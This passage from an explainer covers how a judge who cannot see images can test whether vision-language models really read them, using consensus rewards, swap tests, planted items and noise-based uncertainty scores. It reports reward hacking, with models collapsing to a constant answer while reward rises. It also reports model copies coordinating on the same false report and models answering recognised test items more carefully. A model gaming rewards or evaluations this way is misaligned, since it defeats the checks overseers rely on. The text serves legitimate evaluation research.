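3. Answers that match it earn a reward, and the others earn nothing.
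4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Rewarding a model for giving the same answer across samples turns the resampling check into a training target. A judge who later samples the model ten times is measuring agreement that training has increased.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. The wrong answer will usually win the vote. Right answers then get no reward, so the wrong one becomes more common and wins the next vote more easily. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for an idealised version, that the answer the model initially favours ends up with a probability of 1, even if it is wrong.

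Sampling more answers does not solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 16, 32 and 64 answers per question and found that training was steadier with more answers. But a larger vote only reflects the model's preference more accurately. In the example with 40% and 45%, the wrong answer wins the vote about two times in three with 64 answers, and about 19 times in 20 with a thousand.

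Several experiments have produced models that are consistent but almost always wrong. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, came to answer "1" to practically every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer is 1. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* reports a similar outcome on problems from AIME25, a 2025 mathematics competition. The majority answers were nearly all wrong from the start, but agreement still rose towards 100% and accuracy fell to zero.

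In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), another small model answered "0" to science questions regardless of their content and earned the full reward. On a question about a sugar solution, its working reached the correct 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. A judge who compared only final answers would have found complete agreement, but one who read the working would have noticed the contradiction. Reading the working may not help when the input is a photograph, because a description doesn't come with working that could contradict it.

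Collapse can also follow a period of real improvement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that accuracy on held-out questions peaked and then collapsed at about the time the reward jumped. The paper argues that this is expected if giving the same answer every time is easier to learn than solving the problems. Ease of learning plays the same role here as the effort that Gao and colleagues' students save by not reading the essays.

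### The same reward on images

*First SFT, Second RL, Third UPT* (2025) extends the method to models that take images, rewarding a multimodal model for matching its own majority answer and evaluating it on mathematical problems with pictures. The paper presents the push towards consensus as an advantage because it lets the model make fuller use of what it already knows. That knowledge includes the model's text priors, so the push is also a drawback for a judge of perception.

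*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a worse result with a related method. It fine-tuned a small vision-language model on the model's own consensus answers, drawn from seven attempts at each item, then repeated the process with the updated model, and accuracy fell. The paper suggests that the seven attempts were too alike, so training reinforced early mistakes. The model was trained to imitate the consensus answers and received no reward for agreement, but the feedback loop is the same.

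*TTRSD* (2026) also uses a vote to choose which answers to train on, but it concentrates the training on words whose probability changes most when a blank image replaces the real one. This at least makes the training depend on the image. The paper acknowledges that the vote may still be unreliable when all the answers share an error.

The collapses to "1" and "0" happened in text, so they don't establish how often a vision-language model would settle on one plate or one diagnosis, but the conditions for such a collapse seem to be present. If a model already leans towards melanoma whenever a question mentions a mole, melanoma will tend to win the vote, and training will make the model give that answer more consistently, whatever the photographs show. Other rewards for consistency may be safer. When Han and colleagues trained models to avoid captions that contradicted the models' own short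 answers, the models invented objects less often, perhaps because the short answers were usually right.

### When agreement can replace the truth

*Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) says that rewarding majority answers has improved performance on complex reasoning tasks, although the method can settle on answers that are popular but wrong. In the paper's own version, the model produces its dominant answers and then, after temporarily unlearning some of what it knows, a more varied set. Using both sets to choose the rewarded answer gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote on eight benchmarks and made training steadier.

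*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why wrong votes need not do much harm. Training adjusts a model on whole batches of questions, so the paper examines whether the errors in the votes have a common component. If one question wrongly rewards "7" and another wrongly rewards "12", their effects may largely cancel out, and what remains can resemble training on correct answers. If every wrong vote rewards "1", the effects don't cancel. According to the paper, it is still unsettled when training without correct answers works.

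The correct answer therefore needs to be the model's most common answer on most of the training questions, and the remaining errors should not all be biased in the same direction. The outcome may also depend on the start of training. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats training as a race between the leading answers and predicts beforehand which questions are still undecided. After training, increased agreement is not by itself evidence of success. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that a model's majority share grew much faster when it trained on votes than when it trained on correct answers. Developers need some questions with known answers to check whether accuracy also rose.

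Training can include safeguards too. Some methods discard votes that are too close, and others intervene when the correct answer starts to disappear from the samples. *Don't Peek at the Answer* prevents the reward from acting directly on the words of the final answer, and accuracy stayed close to that of training on correct answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, says that the safeguards help but that consensus gives "no independent guarantee of correctness".

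The conditions for success are probably harder to meet with photographs than with mathematical problems, because the text prior can favour the same wrong answer in every sample.

### Coordination on purpose

Peer prediction has recently returned as a way to evaluate and train language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that the method resists deception even when no stronger model is available as judge. Its theorems cover only a model that deceives alone. For example, if one model invents a plate while the others read it from the photograph, it should score lower as a result. The paper calls deception by several models together a challenging problem and offers some initial results on it.

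Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people rewarded for agreeing reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports. Collusion among people doesn't show that models will collude. If two models give the same false report, that isn't evidence of intent, because shared defaults and training can also produce a match.

The standard defences make it harder for reporters to arrange a false report in advance. Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until the reports are in, then choosing at random which ones to compare, and calling in an outside expert if the pattern looks suspicious. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that reporters don't know who their partners are. These defences do much less against two copies of one model, which will follow the same habit without arranging anything. Only the outside expert would catch them.

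A judge who suspects a shared shortcut can remove some of the signals that models might follow, for example by giving the street photograph a different random file name in each session and leaving out the caption. Signals in the photograph itself, such as its brightness or a watermark in the corner, would remain. And if training has taught every model to answer KVD 4817, they will all give that answer whatever the file name is.

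## Can the judge test for sight by changing the input?

A judge that cannot perceive an input file often still controls it. If a model has learned to report the license plate KVD 4817 for every car, the judge can find this out by sending a photograph of a different car and checking whether the answer changes. The judge doesn't need to see either photograph.

A grounded claim depends on the relevant content of the input, so the most direct test is to change that content. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* defines grounding in much the same way. It swaps two images that could each accompany a question and measures how much the model's answer probabilities change. The average change is zero only if the model ignores its images.

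Accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. According to the same paper, a model that ignores images but otherwise learns perfectly pays an average penalty in training of only

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

The first term is the uncertainty (entropy) about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given the image too. Suppose skies are blue, grey and white as often as the model guessed them in the first street example, and the image always determines the answer. The penalty for ignoring the sky is then 0.40, compared with 6.9 for a plate that is equally likely to be any of a thousand strings. A model can do nearly as well on sky colours without using the image, but its answers won't change with the sky when the judge changes the photograph.

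### A judge who cannot tell two balls apart

A colour-blind judge holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. Someone claims that the balls are different colours. The judge shows one ball, puts both behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows a ball again and asks whether it is the same one. A person who sees the colours is right every time. If the balls are the same colour, nobody can do better than guess, and the chance of guessing right in all n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, which is one in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty.

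Computer scientists use stories like this to explain interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions a prover it does not trust. In Esparza's lecture *Interactive Proofs* (2010), a blind verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to switch a red sock and a yellow one between her hands. In Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2007), a woman identifies Coke and Pepsi in unmarked cups 50 times.

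The mathematical version concerns graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. *Proofs that yield nothing but their validity* (1991) showed that a prover can convince a verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic, although nobody knew of an efficient written proof. In the procedure described in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008), the verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, renames its points at random and asks the prover which graph the renamed copy came from. If the graphs are isomorphic, the copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess.

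The renaming matters as much as the coin toss, because the original names would give the answer away. The toss must also stay secret because, as Arora and Barak point out, a prover who knew the result could always answer correctly. They also describe a proof for graphs that works with public coin tosses, but the verifier must be able to check that a graph is a renamed copy, and a blind judge has no comparable check for photographs.

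### The same test with two photographs

A model in a fresh session has no record of the previous photograph, so the judge cannot ask whether the file has changed. The judge can compare the new answer with an earlier one instead:

1. Send photographs A and B in separate sessions and ask for the licence plate in each. Suppose the answers are KVD 4817 for A and RTF 2093 for B. If both answers are the same, choose another question or another photograph.
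2. Have a program save both photographs in the same format, at the same dimensions and at nearly the same file size, without hidden data such as the date and place.
3. Before each round, have the program pick A or B at random, give the copy a new random name and record the choice where the model cannot read it.
4. Attach the copy in a fresh session and ask for the plate in the same words every time, without quoting either earlier answer.
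5. Count a success if the answer matches the one from step 1 for the photograph that the program picked.

An image's dimensions can be a clue because some models process large and small images differently. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) notes that Qwen2.5-VL represents images as sequences of varying length. A model could invent one plate for wide photographs and another for tall ones, and pass the test without reading the plate in either.

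Suppose instead that the model ignores the file and answers KVD 4817 with probability a and RTF 2093 with probability b. It succeeds with probability a/2 + b/2, which cannot exceed one half. A model that always answers KVD 4817 would succeed only when the program picks A, and one that invents a new plate each time would almost never succeed. The limit of one half still holds if the judge accepts near misses, provided that no answer counts as correct for both photographs.

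This is a considerable advantage over resampling and asking several models, where the judge has to estimate how often invented answers match. In this test, the coin flip limits how often a model can succeed by guessing, whatever its habits. Rewarding models for agreement doesn't raise that limit unless they learn to respond to a difference between the two files.

Suppose the test has ten rounds and a model that reads the plates has a 95% chance of giving the expected answer in each round, independently of the others. The table compares this model with the best possible guesser.

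| Successes in ten rounds | Probability if the model reads the plates | Probability for the best guesser | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it reads them, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 613 | 99.8% |
| 9 | 32% | 1.0% | 32 | 97% |
| 8 | 7.5% | 4.4% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 12% | 0.09 | 8% |

If the judge requires ten successes, a model that can read the plates will fail 40% of the time. If the judge accepts nine or ten, that model passes 91% of the time and the best guesser passes 1.1% of the time. Eight successes are weak evidence either way, so the judge should run more rounds.

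### What a perfect score leaves open

At the end of the game with the balls, the colour-blind judge knows that they differ but not which one is red. Cryptographers value this property, and *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that conveys nothing beyond the correctness of the claim. But learning nothing more is a serious limitation for a judge who wants to know what a photograph shows.

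Esparza's prover first says which sock is red, but she would pass just as easily if she always called the yellow one red. In Goldreich's story, the goddess Athena claims that nectar tastes worse from new jars than from old ones, and the gods conclude that she is right after she correctly identifies the source of a hundred glasses. Her answers show only that she can taste a difference, not that nectar from the new jars tastes worse.

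In the same way, a model that always reads KVD 4811 as KVD 4817 will pass the test with photographs, and so will one that names plates according to the brightness of the image. In a real case, Bouchacourt and Baroni's two networks could tell random numbers apart without any meaningful description.

An invented detail can also pass if it depends on something that is really there. Suppose photograph A shows an empty cycle lane and the model adds a cyclist whenever it detects a cycle lane. If photograph B shows a kitchen, the model will report a cyclist for A and none for B in every round. A second street with a cycle lane would be a better choice for B.

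The judge can test whether the model describes part of a file correctly, and not only whether it can tell files apart, by planting items whose content is already known. A program can draw a random plate on a picture of a car and record the string. If it picks from a million strings, each equally likely, a model without the file would guess the right one once in a million tries, so a single correct answer is about as strong as evidence as calling twenty coin tosses correctly in a row. It also shows that the model read that plate correctly, which the swap test can't.

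Other planted items need somebody who knows the answer. For a question about melanoma, they could be photographs of moles with lab-confirmed diagnoses. Mercor's normal ECG worked this way, and it exposed errors that resampling would have missed.

How well a good score predicts performance on the real task depends on the size of the sample and how closely it resembles that task. If a model reads all 20 planted plates correctly, its error rate is unlikely to be above 14%, because a model with a higher error rate would get all 20 right less than 5% of the time. This applies only to plates like the planted ones. A crisp computer-drawn plate is easier to read than a muddy one, so the model may do worse on real photographs.

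A model might also recognise planted items as tests and answer them more carefully. The judge should therefore use ordinary photographs where possible, mix them at random with the real requests and word every request the same way. Pictures from a well-known benchmark are a poor choice, since the model may have been trained on them. Asking the model to read a random code drawn in the corner of each real photograph would confirm that each upload arrived, but it wouldn't show that the rest of the description is based on the photograph.

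### Which changes need a sighted helper

The judge can remove the image, replace it or alter part of it. These changes test the model in different ways, and some require help from a person who can see.

| Change | What a model that uses the image should do | What is enough to pass | Sighted helper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image or send a blank one | Report that there is nothing to see | Noticing that the image is missing or blank | No |
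| Substitute an unrelated image | Point out the mismatch or describe the new subject | Recognising the general subject | No, if the judge has reliable labels for the files |
| Substitute a similar image | Change the details that differ | Distinguishing those details | Usually, to confirm that they differ |
| Alter part of the image | Change its answer about that part | Detecting the change in that part | Usually, to find the part and check the edit |

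The judge can use the swap test without a helper to compare the images if the model's first answers differ. If the model reports different license plate numbers for two street photographs, and keeps giving the same number for each photograph when they are swapped, the judge has some evidence that its answers depend on the images, even without knowing either number. If it reports a blue sky in both, the judge needs a helper to say whether the skies are alike.

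Even people who can see the images find a model's responses harder to judge when the wrong image resembles the right one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* paired questions with wrong images from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray. An audit found that in about two of 3,000 pairs the substitute image might still show what the question asked about. Two people who judged models' responses to such images disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

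Software can sometimes take the helper's place in altering part of an image, as the object detector did when Zhang blurred one region of each photograph. But the software may miss the object or find the wrong one, and the judge won't know.

The judge can make the same changes to recordings. A silent file corresponds to a blank image, and Gemini 1.5 Pro failed a removal test when it invented sounds for silent videos. The studies below tested only images.

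### Adding noise to the whole image

A judge who cannot find the relevant part of a photograph can slightly alter the whole image. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reveals errors that resampling misses. In the paper's example, a model calls a bag a "pouch" in every sample, so its semantic entropy is low although the answer is wrong. After a little random noise is added to the image, its answers vary between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

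Their method, VSE, has the model answer the original question once at temperature zero. It then makes ten noisy copies of the image, asks the same question about each at temperature 1 and groups the answers by meaning. The score measures how far apart the groups are. For three groups it is

U = 2 × (w₁w₂d₁₂ + w₁w₃d₁₃ + w₂w₃d₂₃)

Each w is a group's share of the answers, and each d is the distance in meaning between typical answers from two groups. When every distance is 1, the score is the probability that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, differ in meaning. It is then 0.54 if the model answers "pouch" six times, "bag" three times and "pocket" once, and 0 if all ten answers are identical.

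To find out why resampling fails, Ta and colleagues took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly and separated them by how certain the model's internal representation of the image was. Resampling produced varied answers mainly when the representation was uncertain. When it was certain, the wrong answers stayed much the same until noise was added to the image. Adding noise increased entropy by a fairly small amount on average. The increase was 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, a set of questions whose wording suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. It was 0.08 to 0.09 for the three other combinations of model and question set, and one of those increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

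The table shows the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones with two of the five models.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-VL, resampling | Qwen2.5-VL, VSE | Gemma 3, resampling | Gemma 3, VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILP | 0.535 | 0.650 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLM-are-biased | 0.728 | 0.826 | 0.700 | 0.776 |
| A-OKVQA | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| MM-Vet | 0.716 | 0.781 | 0.722 | 0.778 |
| OK-VQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.703 | 0.715 |

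The improvement ranges from 0.005 to 0.115. Most of it seems to come from the noise, not the new score. On A-OKVQA, adding noise to ordinary semantic entropy raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL from 0.702 to 0.761. The pictures in VLM-are-biased tend to prompt a memorised but wrong answer, so the gain there is encouraging for a judge worried about text priors. But the gain on VILP, which has a similar aim, almost disappears with Gemma 3.

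Ta and colleagues also explain why rewording may be less useful. They asked models several paraphrases of a question about several noisy copies of an image and grouped the answers by meaning. With Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, 54% of the answers in an average group came from the group's most common paraphrase and 39% from its most common noisy copy, so the wording influenced the answers more than the noise did. This may be why VL-Uncertainty, which changes both, often did worse than plain resampling in Wang and colleagues' tests.

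The judge doesn't need help locating the objects in the question and answer, because noise over the whole image worked nearly as well (AUROC 0.783) as noise on those objects (0.791). However, noise everywhere except on those objects still gave 0.752, so the score must partly reflect how easily the answer changes in general, and not only whether the model used the relevant part of the image.

VSE treats a changed answer as a warning, because slight noise should not change what a photograph shows. Its noisy copies, like the slightly altered copies in UHP detection, therefore won't expose a model that reports a blue sky out of habit. A swap test treats an unchanged answer as the warning, so a judge who wants to catch both unstable readings and fixed habits needs to try both a small change and a large one.

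*HEDGE* compares three scores of this kind on questions about radiology and endoscopy images, using LLaVA-Med, Med-Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL. Gautam and colleagues sample answers to the original image and to distorted copies. They found that vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE), an earlier measure that uses both sets of answers, gave the most robust signal of hallucination. It worked best with about 10 to 15 samples, and short labels were easier to compare than full sentences. Errors were easiest to detect in Qwen2.5-VL and hardest in Med-Gemma, so a judge cannot assume that one threshold will suit every model.

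In simplified form, VASE doubles each answer's share with the original image and subtracts its share with the distorted copies, then converts the results into probabilities and calculates their entropy. Suppose a model answers "normal" 80% of the time and "abnormal" 20% of the time for the original. If distortion changes this to 50% each, the entropy is 0.54. If distortion changes nothing, the entropy is 0.65, so the answer looks more suspect because it did not depend on the clear image. This improves on scores that only reward steadiness. But if the model answers "normal" every time, the entropy is still 0, so VASE, like those scores, fails to detect a model that gives the same answer out of habit.

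### Training models to decline the wrong image

A developer can also use changed inputs in training. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* first trained the part of the model that links images to text to match questions with the right images. It then trained models on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with its correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. The target answer was to decline for every image except the correct one. The paper then tested the models on 1,000 other questions in ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents.

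The paper counts an answer as a mirage when the model responds as if a blank or wrong image contained the information needed to answer the question. Across 15 combinations of model and random seed, training cut mirage rates on these images from 45–88% to 2.9–18.1%. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate for the one model tested fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, with almost no change in accuracy on valid images.

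The main judge in these tests, GPT-5.5, did not see the images but read captions that another model had written from them. When it received the images instead, it gave the same verdict on 97.9% of 12,000 responses. A blind judge with a good independent description may therefore do almost as well on this task as one that sees the images. Comparison with human labels suggests that the judge called too many responses mirages, so the true mirage rates are probably lower than those reported.

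Results differ greatly between kinds of invalid image, which the averages don't show. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs. The likelihood ratios compare how often the model answers a question about a valid image (97.4% before training and 85.2% after) with how often it answers as if an invalid image were valid.

| Invalid image | Mirages before | Mirages after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
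|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 213 |
| From another domain | 23.7% | 3.5% | 4.1 | 24 |
| From the same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% | 2.6 | 3.5 |

After training, an answer is strong evidence that the image was not blank, but only weak evidence that it was the right patient's chest X-ray, so it would give little protection to a hospital that had mixed up two X-rays.

The drawback is that models also refuse valid images more often after training. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these refusals rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs that differed only in random seed. In a second run of InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on them fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%. Developers can adjust this balance afterwards by changing the threshold. In one run of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced refusals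 from 29% to 10% but raised mirages from 6% to 10%.

A judge who cannot retrain the model can ask it to decline when the image doesn't support an answer, but the model then refuses more valid images. On a smaller set of questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mirage rate of 7.0% with such an instruction and refused 38.0% of valid images. Asking the model first to classify whether the image supported the question reduced the mirage rate to 0.8%, but it then refused 71.4% of valid images. An instruction to answer directly doubled the untrained model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

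Training on blank images alone can make the simplest test misleading. The paper retrained the same model with different sets of examples and measured mirages on each kind of invalid image:

| Training examples | Blank | Same domain | Another domain | Refusals on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
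| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

After training on valid and blank images, the model passed the blank test perfectly but still produced mirages for more than nine in ten wrong images. Every blank image was completely black, so the model could learn to decline black images without comparing them with the question. A judge who replaced the street photograph with a black rectangle would record ten successes out of ten, even if the model invented every plate it reported for a real photograph.

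Also training the model on wrong images teaches it to decline when the image and question don't match, but may not improve its reading of images that do match. On HallusionBench, for which Guan and colleagues edited images to test whether a model's answers change accordingly, the fully trained model scored 56.7% and the original 56.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judges who need to trust the model's reading of the license plate should therefore test it with a similar photograph of another car, even if it declines to answer for every blank or unrelated image.
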